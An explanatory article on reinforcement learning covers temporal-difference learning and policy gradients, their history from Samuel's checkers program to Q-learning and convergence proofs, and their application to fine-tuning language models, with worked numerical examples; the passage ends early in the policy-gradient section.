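# Temporal-difference learning and policy gradients: their origins, their use in games and conversational models, and what they imply for behaviour

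## The learning problem and its basic terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by acting and receiving numerical scores, called rewards, for what it does. In supervised learning, the more familiar kind, the trainer supplies examples labelled with the right answer, such as a photograph labelled "cat" or an email labelled "spam". A reinforcement learner isn't given the right answers, so it has to try actions and shift towards the ones that bring more reward. This is difficult because an action's reward may come much later, and an action that brings a small reward now may lead to much worse results afterwards.

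Two families of methods dominate the field. Temporal-difference learning trains a program to predict future reward by comparing each prediction with the next. Policy-gradient methods adjust the program's choices directly, in small steps towards higher reward. Researchers have used the two, separately and together, to build programs that play backgammon and Go and to fine-tune the language models behind conversational assistants. Discussing how such training affects a system's behaviour requires a few terms, most of them decades older than these language models.

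### States, actions and rewards

The problem is usually described as an agent interacting with an environment. The agent is whatever picks the actions. It need not have intentions, so a lookup table that pairs each board position with a move counts as an agent. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each step the agent receives a *state*, which is a description of the current situation, and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a *reward*, which is always a single number, and the next state. Many tasks break into separate attempts, called *episodes*, such as single games or single trips through a maze.

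Most of the theory assumes that the state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. A problem with this property is a Markov decision process. A chess position nearly meets this assumption, but a player also needs to know a few things the board doesn't show, such as whether the king has already moved. A single frame of a video game falls well short, because it doesn't show which way a ball is moving. A common remedy is to treat the last few frames together as the state.

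Designers specify the goal through the reward, which is the learner's only information about what they want. If they reward a chess program for taking pieces, it may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

### Return and the discount factor

A program that cared only about the next reward would never sacrifice a piece to win. What these methods try to raise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from some moment on, usually with later rewards counted for less. Writing $r_t$ for the reward that follows the action at step $t$, the return from that step is

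$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

where $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. The right-hand form matters more than it may seem to. It splits the return into the next reward and the discounted return from the next step, and temporal-difference learning is built on that split.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, gives a numerical example. Suppose an agent earns a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the goal is 15 steps away, the return is $0.99^{15}$, or about 0.86; if it is 17 steps away, the return is about 0.84. The shorter route has a slightly higher return, even though the reward itself does not depend on speed. With $\gamma = 1$, both routes have a return of exactly 1, so an agent in a maze would have no reason to get out quickly. With $\gamma = 0$, only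 the immediate reward counts.

Discounting also has a mathematical purpose, since without it the rewards in a task that never ends could add up to infinity. It can be treated as a chance of $1 - \gamma$ that the task stops after each step. An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ that acts ten times a second would then have an average of about two seconds left. The choice of $\gamma$ affects which behaviour scores best, whatever the designers' reason for it.

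### Policies, values and advantages

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. Usually it is a probability distribution, $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A *value function* is an estimate of the expected return, either from a state or from an action taken in a state. The exact quantities behind these estimates are

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

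The superscript shows which policy the value is for, because a state's value depends on the policy being followed. A chess position may have a high value for a grandmaster but a low value for a beginner who will blunder two moves later. Value also differs from reward, since a state that gives no reward itself can still have a high value if rewards tend to follow it.

The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state:

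$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose a policy goes left three times out of four in some state and right otherwise, and the expected return is 0.4 after left and 0.8 after right. The state's value is then $0.75 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.5$, so right has an advantage of +0.3 and left has one of −0.1. A learner that reinforced every action with a positive return would reinforce both. The advantage is relative to the policy's current behaviour. If training continues until the policy always goes right, the state's value equals the expected return from going right, and the advantage of going right falls to zero.

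### Credit assignment, and whether to wait for the outcome

A game of chess can run to forty moves a side and produce a single result. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later reward. The crudest solution is to give every move equal credit or blame for the result. This works over enough games, since good moves appear more often in wins than in losses. But a single game provides little evidence about any one move, because a player who blunders and still wins through the opponent's mistakes gives the blunder as much credit as the winning move.

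Monte Carlo methods learn only after an episode ends, using the actual return. The alternative is *bootstrapping*, which corrects a prediction towards a later prediction instead of the final outcome.

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, illustrated the choice with a weather forecaster who estimates every day how likely it is to rain on Saturday. On Monday he puts the chance at 50%, and on Tuesday at 75%. If he learns in the conventional way, he waits until Saturday and then corrects all the week's forecasts, raising his estimate for days like Monday if it rained and lowering it if it did not. If he learns by temporal differences, he raises his estimate for days like Monday as soon as he makes Tuesday's forecast. The size of the shift depends on the *TD error*, which is the reward received plus the discounted next prediction, minus the current prediction.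 Here there is no reward before Saturday and no discounting, so the TD error is $0.75 - 0.50 = 0.25$.

Count rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. The forecaster who waits for Saturday's weather then finds an error of either +0.5 or −0.5 in his Monday estimate. If Tuesday's 75% was accurate, these errors average $0.75 \times 0.5 - 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ over many such weeks. The temporal-difference forecaster had the same figure on Tuesday, without the swings. But if Tuesday's forecast was bad and the real chance of rain was 40%, waiting would produce an average correction of −0.1, and the temporal-difference forecaster has moved Monday's estimate the wrong way. Bootstrapping reduces noise but depends on later predictions that may be wrong. The scheme stays tied to the actual weather because the forecaster corrects Friday's estimate against what happens on Saturday. He corrects Thursday's estimate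 against Friday's, and over many weeks the information works its way back to Monday.

Sutton claimed that the method spreads the computation over the week and needs less memory, and that it tends to learn more from the same experience. On the second claim, he asked how a possibly inaccurate prediction could be a better standard than the real outcome, and answered with an example from a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses nine times in ten. One day a position he has never seen leads into the bad one, and this time he happens to win. A learner that waits for outcomes will rate the new position as a winner because of that one game, whereas a learner that bootstraps will rate it as another bad position, which is much more likely to be correct. The example depends on the player already knowing the intermediate position well. Early in training, every prediction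 is poor, so bootstrapping doesn't have this advantage.

The two approaches are the same for one class of problems. If the forecaster predicts only the next day's weather, for example, he learns all at once whether each forecast was right, with no later prediction in between.

### What to learn, and from whose actions

A system can act on learned values alone by estimating the value of each available action and choosing the one with the highest. (Values of states would be enough only if the system also knew where each action leads.) It can also do without values and adjust the policy's *parameters*, the numbers that fix its probabilities, in the direction that raises expected return fastest, called the *policy gradient*. Many systems combine the two, using a learned value function, the *critic*, to judge the actions of a separately trained policy, the *actor*. Learning the policy directly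 is convenient when the actions form a continuous range, such as steering angles, because the system does not have to search the range for the action with the highest value. However, *Reinforcement Learning* notes that estimates of the gradient can be very noisy, which slows learning.

Learning is *on-policy* when the policy being learned about also produces the data, and *off-policy* when the data come from a different policy, for instance from human demonstrations or the records of an earlier version of the system. Methods that learn values and methods that learn policies can each be of either kind. For example, Q-learning, a well-known way of learning action values, is off-policy, while its close relative SARSA is on-policy.

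On-policy learning needs fresh data after every change to the policy, and it provides information only about actions the policy takes. If the probability of an action is close to zero, even a large reward for it will have little effect, because the system almost never takes it. Designers therefore build in some exploration, for example by having the system act at random one time in ten. Off-policy learning can reuse old data, but it has to correct for the difference between the policy that produced the data and the current one. The usual correction, *importance sampling*, weights each recorded action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. An action with probability 0.4 under the current policy and 0.2 under the old one therefore counts double.

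### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one of them. The model is therefore already a policy in the sense defined above, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses "model" and "policy" interchangeably. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token, chosen from 32,000 to 128,000 options according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Training needs no separate policy network. It adjusts the existing model's parameters to make high-scoring text more probable.

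The reward often comes only at the end. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) formalizes this by giving every token a reward of zero except the last, which marks the end of the response. That token receives the score of the whole response. The score might come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, or from a *reward model*, a network trained on human comparisons of answers. There is no discounting because every response eventually ends.

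The value of an unfinished response is then the expected score if the model continues from there. Appending a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so the token's advantage is the value of the text with it minus the value of the text without it. (For the last token, the actual score replaces the first of these values.) If a model would go on to solve a problem 60% of the time from the text so far, and 75% of the time once it has written the next token, that token has an advantage of 0.15. This is the same calculation as in the Saturday forecast, with a half-written solution in place of the middle of the week. Han and Hu observe that token advantages are often difficult to estimate, because doing so would require a value function for unfinished responses, which would supply figures like the 60% and 75% here.

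Many methods don't assign credit to individual tokens. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts the length of a single response at about 500 tokens for easy mathematics and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Some widely used algorithms give every token in a response the same advantage. Zhang considers this crude but workable for shorter responses. It works less well when the model acts as an agent that browses the web or runs code over 10 to 100 or more turns, because one wrong step on turn 3 can lead to dozens of correct later steps being penalised equally. In that setting it can make more sense to treat a whole reply as one action. The environment also becomes unpredictable, since the same action can return different web pages or program outputs, and the model may not see everything that matters, so the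 simple subtraction above no longer gives the exact advantage.

According to Han and Hu, training of this sort is typically off-policy in practice, although it looks on-policy because the model learns from its own responses. One piece of software generates the responses and another computes the updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when they use identical parameters. The responses may also come from a version of the model that is a few updates old. Small discrepancies compound over a long response. If the ratio of the two probabilities were 1.01 at every token, the ratio for a 1,000-token response would be about 21,000. Engineers often cap such ratios or correct each token separately, which makes training more stable but introduces some systematic error.

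### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help explain how these methods shape behaviour, and they answer different questions. A proof establishes what an algorithm must do under certain assumptions, such as whether its predictions settle on the correct values. Those assumptions may include a table with a separate entry for every state, which no language model has. Game records are good evidence of whether a method can produce skill that nobody programmed in, because the result of a game is hard to dispute. But a winning program has many parts, and the record alone seldom shows which ones mattered. Establishing cause and effect requires a controlled experiment, in which researchers train systems that differ in one respect, such as the reward, and compare what they do. Researchers must then judge how far the result applies to larger systems. Observing systems in use can establish that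 a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, and sometimes how often. It provides much weaker evidence about which part of the training was responsible, since developers tend to change many things between releases.

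## Temporal-difference learning: origin, algorithm and proofs

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the earliest known program to learn by temporal differences almost thirty years before Sutton published a theory of the method. The ideas developed in between came from psychology and control engineering as much as from computing. The later proofs cover much simpler systems than those now in use.

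### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of board features, such as which side had more pieces. The program then worked backwards, assuming it would pick the moves with the highest scores and its opponent would pick those with the lowest. This gave it a move to play and a "backed-up" score for the current position.

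Samuel wanted the program to find the weights itself. At each turn it compared its score for the board on the previous turn with the backed-up score for the current board, and he called the difference *delta*. If delta was positive, the earlier score had probably been too low, so the program shifted weight towards the features that had counted in that position's favour. (It did this indirectly, by setting the weights from running correlations between each feature's sign and delta's.) Samuel noted that if the score of a position always matched the score at the end of the most likely line of play, using it would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of the game.

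A simpler version of the program just stored positions with their backed-up scores. Suppose it searched three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and reached a stored position whose score had also come from a three-move search. The new score then drew on six moves of lookahead, although the program had searched only three, and later scores could build on it. But the program also needed what Samuel called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, almost every line of play leads to a position that the program scores as winning, so the scores gave no preference to the shortest. Samuel solved this by shrinking a score slightly each time the program passed it back a move, which works like the discount factor in the maze example.

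To test the learning, Samuel had two copies of the program play each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed during each game and took over Alpha's when Alpha won. In four successive blocks of seven games, Alpha won three, six, five and two. These results don't measure Alpha's progress, because Beta was improving too, but Alpha's play was described as "extremely poor" in the first block and as that of "a better-than-average player" by the last. Samuel thought the learning surprisingly fast but erratic, since at least 20 different features had held the largest weight at some point. He concluded that a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

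Accounts differ on how strong Samuel's checkers program became. Sutton wrote that it came to rival human masters, but Samuel reported in a later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that an improved version still could not outplay them. Barto, who supervised Sutton's doctorate, also put the program below expert level in his 2019 retrospective, *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*.

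Sutton pointed out that Samuel's program adjusted each score to match the next but never corrected the last one against the result of the game. A function that gave every position the same score would therefore make every delta zero, yet be useless for choosing moves. Samuel knew of this problem and tried to discourage it by fixing the weight on piece advantage by hand. He also observed that reversing the sign of that term would produce a program that got better at losing its pieces. The adjustable weights could still, in principle, cancel the fixed one. The program sometimes got worse with practice, and Samuel found that setting its largest weight to zero made it improve again. He thought this freed it from a local optimum. Sutton suggested that the program might instead have escaped from scores that changed little during a game and had little to do with winning.

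### From conditioning to pole balancing

Barto's work began in the late 1970s with a hypothesis of the physiologist Harry Klopf, that single neurons act to increase a local form of pleasure and reduce a local form of pain. The hypothesis drew on the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response that was followed by satisfaction. Barto and Sutton, then a graduate student, searched earlier research for programs that learned this way and were surprised to find few. Many researchers who described their programs as learning by trial and error had in fact built supervised learners.

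The other half of the idea came from experiments on classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. A dog that hears a bell before every meal begins to salivate at the bell. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of such learning, the association changes in proportion to the difference between the reward the animal receives and the reward it predicted. The model treats each trial as a single event. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, explains that the temporal-difference model he developed with Sutton extends it to the timing of events within a trial. When the bell rings, the prediction of food rises, and this rise is an error the animal can learn from. A light that regularly comes before the bell can therefore become a predictor of food too.

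Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, applied the idea to a pole hinged to a movable cart. The system had to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart, and its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of its track. This signal might come many pushes after the mistake. One part of the system, now called the actor, chose the pushes, and the other, now called the critic, learned to predict failure.

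Suppose a failure counts as −1 and there is no discounting. If the critic's prediction is −0.2 and a push tilts the pole so that the prediction falls to −0.6, the TD error is −0.4, and the actor becomes less likely to push that way in that situation. If the next push brings the prediction back up to −0.3, the error is +0.3. The actor can learn from both errors without waiting for the pole to fall, and the same errors train the critic. As Barto puts it, the actor can focus on the immediate signal and still learn to do well in the long run, because the signal includes a prediction of what will follow. As in the board-game example, this works only once the predictions are roughly right.

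Neuroscientists later found a similar signal in the brain. In Wolfram Schultz's laboratory, dopamine neurons in monkeys fired in a burst when the animals received unexpected juice. Once a cue reliably came before the juice, the burst moved to the cue, and if the juice failed to arrive, firing dropped below its normal rate when it was due. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) pointed out that a TD error would follow the same pattern, because the cue raises the prediction, fully predicted juice leaves no error, and missing juice leaves a negative one. In his retrospective, Barto called it almost universally accepted that these bursts signal errors in predicting reward, but said only that they might be TD errors. Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured dopamine release in mice and argued instead that it helps animals look back from a reward to its likely cause. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023)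 argued that dopamine sets how fast mice learn from their actions and does not carry the error itself. But Qian and colleagues (2025) found that a TD model could explain their recordings if it represented the time between trials properly, and that the model of Jeong and colleagues could not. The algorithm's mathematical guarantees do not depend on this dispute.

### The update rule

The basic algorithm, TD(0), estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy. After every step it makes the correction

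$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the TD error. The *step size* $\alpha$, a small positive number, sets how far the estimate moves towards its target, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$.

This target comes from the recursive form of the return. Taking averages on both sides of $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$ gives the *Bellman equation*, which the true values satisfy in every state:

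$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s\,\big]$$

Richard Bellman's *dynamic programming*, developed in the 1950s, solves such equations by sweeping repeatedly through all the states. It requires the probability of every transition, and the sweeps take too long when there are many states. Backgammon, which the program TD-Gammon later learned to play well, has about $10^{20}$. In *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, Barto, Sutton and Watkins derive the TD update by replacing both unknown averages with samples, using the reward received and the estimated value of the state reached. The learner then needs no model and concentrates on the states it visits. Samuel and Bellman worked on closely related ideas in the same decade, but Barto found no reference by either to the other's work.

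A target can also look further ahead, by adding up $n$ actual rewards before using an estimate:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

Errors in the value estimate affect the $n$-step target less, because $\gamma^n$ multiplies them. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, an error of 1 in the final estimate shifts the target by only about 0.35. However, the additional rewards add noise, and the learner must wait longer to compute the target.

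Sutton's example of a novel position that leads to a known bad one shows how the noise differs between the two methods. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the bad position leads to a win in one game in ten, its value is 0.1. A learner that waits for the outcome corrects the novel position towards 1 after one game in ten and towards 0 after the other nine. Its targets average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, whereas TD(0) has a target of 0.1 every time. Sutton also described how TD(0) can go wrong here. If the bad position usually loses but always wins when reached from the novel one, TD(0) would still rate the novel position as bad, because it assumes that how the player reached a position doesn't affect what follows. When the state leaves out something relevant about the past, bootstrapping can therefore preserve a mistake that learning from the true outcomes would correct.

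### TD(λ) and the link to supervised learning

Sutton's family of algorithms, TD(λ), runs from TD(0) to ordinary supervised learning. Consider a sequence of predictions $P_1, P_2, \ldots, P_m$ of one final outcome $z$, with no intermediate rewards or discounting, and write $P_{m+1}$ for $z$. The error in any prediction is the sum of all the later changes in prediction:

$$z - P_t = (P_{t+1} - P_t) + (P_{t+2} - P_{t+1}) + \cdots + (z - P_m)$$

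The intermediate terms cancel. If the forecast chance of rain on Saturday goes from 0.5 on Monday to 0.75 on Tuesday and 0.6 on Wednesday, and it then rains, Monday's error of 0.5 is the sum of the later changes, $0.25 - 0.15 + 0.4$. A supervised learner applies the whole 0.5 on Saturday, but it could get the same total by adding 0.25 on Tuesday, subtracting 0.15 on Wednesday and adding 0.4 on Saturday.

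Each time the prediction changes, TD(1) corrects every earlier prediction in the sequence by the full change. Sutton proved that when predictions are weighted sums of the inputs and the weights stay fixed until the sequence ends, TD(1) produces the same total change in the weights as the Widrow–Hoff rule, a standard method of supervised learning. TD(1) doesn't have to store the whole sequence, only a running total for each weight of how strongly the past predictions depended on it.

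For other values of λ, the correction to a prediction made $k$ steps before the latest one shrinks by a factor of $\lambda^k$:

$$\Delta w_t = \alpha\,(P_{t+1} - P_t)\,e_t, \qquad e_t = \nabla_w P_t + \lambda e_{t-1}$$

Here $w$ denotes the weights, and the gradient $\nabla_w P_t$ gives the effect of each weight on the current prediction. The running total $e_t$, now called an *eligibility trace*, counts older predictions less when $\lambda$ is below 1. It counts only the latest prediction when $\lambda = 0$, which gives TD(0), and all predictions equally when $\lambda = 1$, which gives TD(1).

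### The random walk

Sutton compared these algorithms on a random walk along seven states in a row, A to G. Every walk starts at D and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A or G. The outcome is 1 at G and 0 at A, so the correct value of each state is the chance of finishing at G from there. For B to F, these values are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

Suppose all five values start at 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and the walk goes straight from D through E and F to G. The TD(0) error is zero on the steps from D to E and from E to F, because the two states have equal values. The step from F to G gives an error of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the value of F rises to 0.55. A Monte Carlo update moves the values of D, E and F towards the outcome of 1, so all three rise to 0.55.

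If the same walk happens again, the value of D doesn't change under TD(0), because E is still at 0.5 when the learner compares them. But E now leads to F, which is at 0.55, so E rises by $0.1 \times 0.05$ to 0.505, and F rises by $0.1 \times 0.45$ to 0.595. In the table, which also shows TD(0.5) for comparison, all changes are applied at the end of each walk.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0), after one walk | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
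| TD(0), after two | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.595 |
| TD(0.5), after one walk | 0.513 | 0.525 | 0.550 |
| TD(0.5), after two | 0.526 | 0.550 | 0.595 |
| Monte Carlo, after one walk | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Monte Carlo, after two | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Correct value | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.833 |

TD(0) passes information back slowly and would need a third walk to change D. Monte Carlo has brought E closer to its correct value than TD(0) has, but it has also moved D away from its correct value, because both walks happened to finish on the right. Two walks are too few to show which effect matters more.

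Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and tried seven values of λ from 0 to 1. In one experiment he presented each set repeatedly until the predictions stopped changing, then measured how far they were from the correct values. The error was smallest for TD(0) and largest for TD(1), even though TD(1) reproduces the Widrow–Hoff rule, which minimises the error on the training data. With only ten walks, the training data contain chance variation, so the predictions that fit them best aren't the best for new walks.

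In the other experiment, each learner was trained on its ten walks only once. The best λ was then about 0.3, and TD(0) did worse because it passes information along the chain slowly. Every value of λ below 1 still did better than 1, and did so over a wider range of step sizes. The task suits temporal-difference learning, however, since the next state depends only on the current one and every state has its own stored estimate.

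Sutton also proved a theorem that explains the repeated-training result. If the learner replays the data enough times with a small enough step size, TD(0) settles on the values that would be exactly right if each transition's true probability matched its frequency in the data. It does this without counting the transitions. In the board-game example, TD(0) therefore gives the novel position the same value as the bad one, an estimate that draws on every game in which the bad position appeared. Sutton did not prove that temporal-difference methods learn faster in general from a single pass.

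### Q-learning and Sarsa

TD(0) evaluates a policy but doesn't choose actions. For that, a learner without a model of its environment needs the action values $Q(s,a)$. The same split of the return gives a Bellman equation for the actions of a fixed policy:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_t + \gamma Q^\pi(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\,\big]$$

Replacing the average with one observed step gives the algorithm Sarsa, which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994:

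$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\,\big]$$

The name Sarsa comes from the five items the algorithm uses, $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$: a state, action and reward, followed by the next state and action.

For the best possible policy, the value of the next state is the value of its best action. The optimal values therefore satisfy

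$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1},a')\mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\,\big]$$

Sampling this equation gives Q-learning, from Christopher Watkins's doctoral thesis of 1989:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\,\big]$$

The Sarsa and Q-learning updates differ in one term. Sarsa uses the value of the action the system takes next, while Q-learning uses the highest value among the available actions, whichever one the system takes.

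Suppose the next state offers two actions with estimated values of 0.8 and 0.2, and the learner takes the better one 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time to explore. With no immediate reward or discounting, Q-learning's target is always 0.8. Sarsa's target is sometimes 0.8 and sometimes 0.2, with an average of $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.77$. Sarsa therefore learns the value of acting with exploration, while Q-learning learns the value of acting without it. This difference makes Q-learning off-policy and also affects how the two methods respond to interruption. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented Q-learning to control engineers as a computationally simple way to learn optimal control without first building a model of the system.

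Q-learning can overestimate values because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates, even when each estimate is right on average. If two actions are both worth 0 and their independent estimates are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the higher estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5. The overestimate then spreads as Q-learning passes estimates from state to state.

### What the proofs cover

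Sutton proved in 1988 that TD(0)'s predictions converge on average to the correct values for processes like the random walk, in which the states' inputs are linearly independent (no state's inputs are a weighted sum of the others'). Individual predictions keep fluctuating if the step size is fixed. He left open whether the result held for λ between 0 and 1, and Dayan showed in 1992 that it did.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the optimal action values. In *The Challenge of Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton (1992) called this a landmark result. The proof requires a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, bounded rewards, and data that keep including every action in every state. The step sizes must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A step size of $1/n$ on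 the $n$th visit meets both conditions.

Convergence is easiest to understand without noise. If every entry in the table is wrong by at most 10, the maximum over the next actions is also wrong by at most 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an exact update of the whole table leaves errors of at most 9, another leaves at most 8.1, and so on towards zero. With real data, the shrinking step sizes average out the randomness. The actions can come from almost any policy that keeps trying all of them, so the system need not behave well while it learns. Sarsa evaluates the policy it follows, so its exploration must also fall gradually to zero for it to reach the same optimal values.

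A table is impossible for chess positions or camera images, so larger systems compute values from a limited number of adjustable weights. This is *function approximation*. It allows a system to generalise to states it has never visited, but a correction to one state now changes others as well. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) studied the linear case, in which the value is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that TD(λ) converges with probability 1 if the learner updates states as often as the policy visits them. Its final error, averaged over states in the same proportions, is at most

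$$\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

times the smallest error that the features allow. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is 1 for $\lambda = 1$, about 11 for $\lambda = 0.9$, and 100 for $\lambda = 0$. These are upper limits, and actual errors can be much smaller. But they show that convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy. With a table the features can represent the correct values exactly, so the smallest possible error is zero and the factor makes no difference.

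Sutton and Barto's textbook, as quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*, calls a value function a "critic" only if it learns by bootstrapping and forms part of the actor's training target. The textbook explains that only bootstrapping introduces a systematic error that, even after unlimited training, depends on how well the approximation fits.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also gave an example in which values are a nonlinear function of the weights and TD learning diverges, meaning that the weights grow without limit. It diverges even with data from the policy being evaluated. Neural networks are nonlinear, so the convergence theorem does not cover them.

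### How the estimates can grow without limit

Off-policy data can cause divergence even in the linear case. Take two states that share one weight $w$, with the value of the first equal to $w$ and the value of the second equal to $2w$. The first state always leads to the second, and all rewards are zero, so the correct answer is $w = 0$. The TD error on moving from the first state to the second is $2\gamma w - w$, and the update is

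$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma w - w) = \big[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big]\,w$$

If $\gamma$ is above 0.5, the factor in brackets is above 1, and repeated updates of the first state move $w$ further from zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ the factor is 1.08, so 100 updates multiply $w$ by about 2,200. Each update raises the first state's value towards its target, but it raises the second state's value twice as much, so the target rises faster than the estimate.

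Three ingredients produce this result, and removing any one of them prevents it:

- With a separate table entry for each state, correcting the first state would leave the second alone. The first state's value would settle at $\gamma$ times the second's.
- Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return, which is zero. Each update would multiply $w$ by $1 - \alpha$, or 0.9.
- With on-policy data, the learner would update the second state as often as it reached it. If the episode ends there with no reward, the TD error is $-2w$, and it changes $w$ by $-4\alpha w$ because the second state's value is twice as sensitive to $w$. Combined with the increase of $0.08w$ from the first state, this multiplies $w$ by 0.68 in each episode.

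The unbalanced data in the example could easily arise in practice, for instance when the policy that produced the records usually takes an action in the second state that the policy under evaluation would never take. Importance sampling then gives those steps a weight of zero, and most of the remaining steps are transitions from the first state to the second.

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto call this combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the *deadly triad*. Learning can diverge when all three are present, but it does not always do so. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, combined all three, using a neural network as the function approximator. It computed its targets from an older copy of the network to keep them steadier. Sutton, Maei and colleagues (2009) published variants of TD learning that provably converge with linear approximation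 and off-policy data, but this guarantee does not extend to general neural networks.

### Errors over long tasks

A learner that avoids divergence can still do badly on long tasks. In a task of 1,000 steps with a reward only at the end, TD(0) estimates the first state's value through a chain of 1,000 predictions. Without discounting, an overestimate of 0.01 at every link makes that value too high by 10. Random errors would partly cancel, but the maximum in Q-learning biases them upward. Discounting limits the total error to $0.01/(1-\gamma)$, or 1 for $\gamma = 0.99$, but a final reward of 1 would then be worth only about 0.00004 at the start, far less than the error. Lowering $\gamma$ further would make this worse.

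Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data would solve the problem. They studied offline learning, which trains a system on a fixed set of recorded experience, and used up to 1,000 times as much data as is typical. Many existing algorithms stopped improving well short of the best possible performance on difficult tasks. The researchers suspected that the length of the tasks was the cause, and found that methods which shorten the chain of predictions helped substantially. One such method uses the $n$-step targets described above. With $n = 50$, a 1,000-step task needs a chain of 20 predictions. But the 50 rewards in each target come from the recorded policy's actions, so without a correction the estimate partly reflects that policy and not the one the system is trying to learn. Another method uses one policy to choose intermediate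 goals and a second to reach them.

Later in 2025, in *Transitive RL*, Park and other colleagues proposed a different remedy for tasks where the system must reach a given goal. Their method estimates the value of a long route from the values of two shorter ones that meet at an intermediate state, and divides those in the same way. In principle, a route of 1,024 steps then needs 10 rounds of halving instead of a chain of 1,024 predictions. The method did better than earlier offline algorithms on the longest tasks the researchers tried. It depends on being able to split a route to a goal in two, and a task with an arbitrary reward may not have this structure.

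## Policy gradients: origin, algorithm and proofs

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from learned values. They start with a policy that acts partly at random and shift its probabilities towards the actions that earned more reward. The simplest versions learn no values at all, so they avoid the long chains of predictions in which bootstrapping errors build up. However, their updates are much noisier, and most of the later work on policy-gradient methods tried to reduce that noise or limit the damage it does.

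### From learning automata to REINFORCE

The simplest ancestor of these methods is the *learning automaton*, which chooses repeatedly among a few actions and stores a probability for each. In one scheme for two actions, known as linear reward-inaction, the automaton shifts its probabilities towards the action it has just taken if the reward was 1, and leaves them alone if the reward was 0. Let $p$ be the probability of the first action, and let $y$ be 1 if the automaton took that action and 0 if it took the other. The change is then

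$$\Delta p = \alpha\, r\,(y - p)$$

With $p = 0.5$ and a step size of 0.1, a reward for the first action raises $p$ to 0.55.

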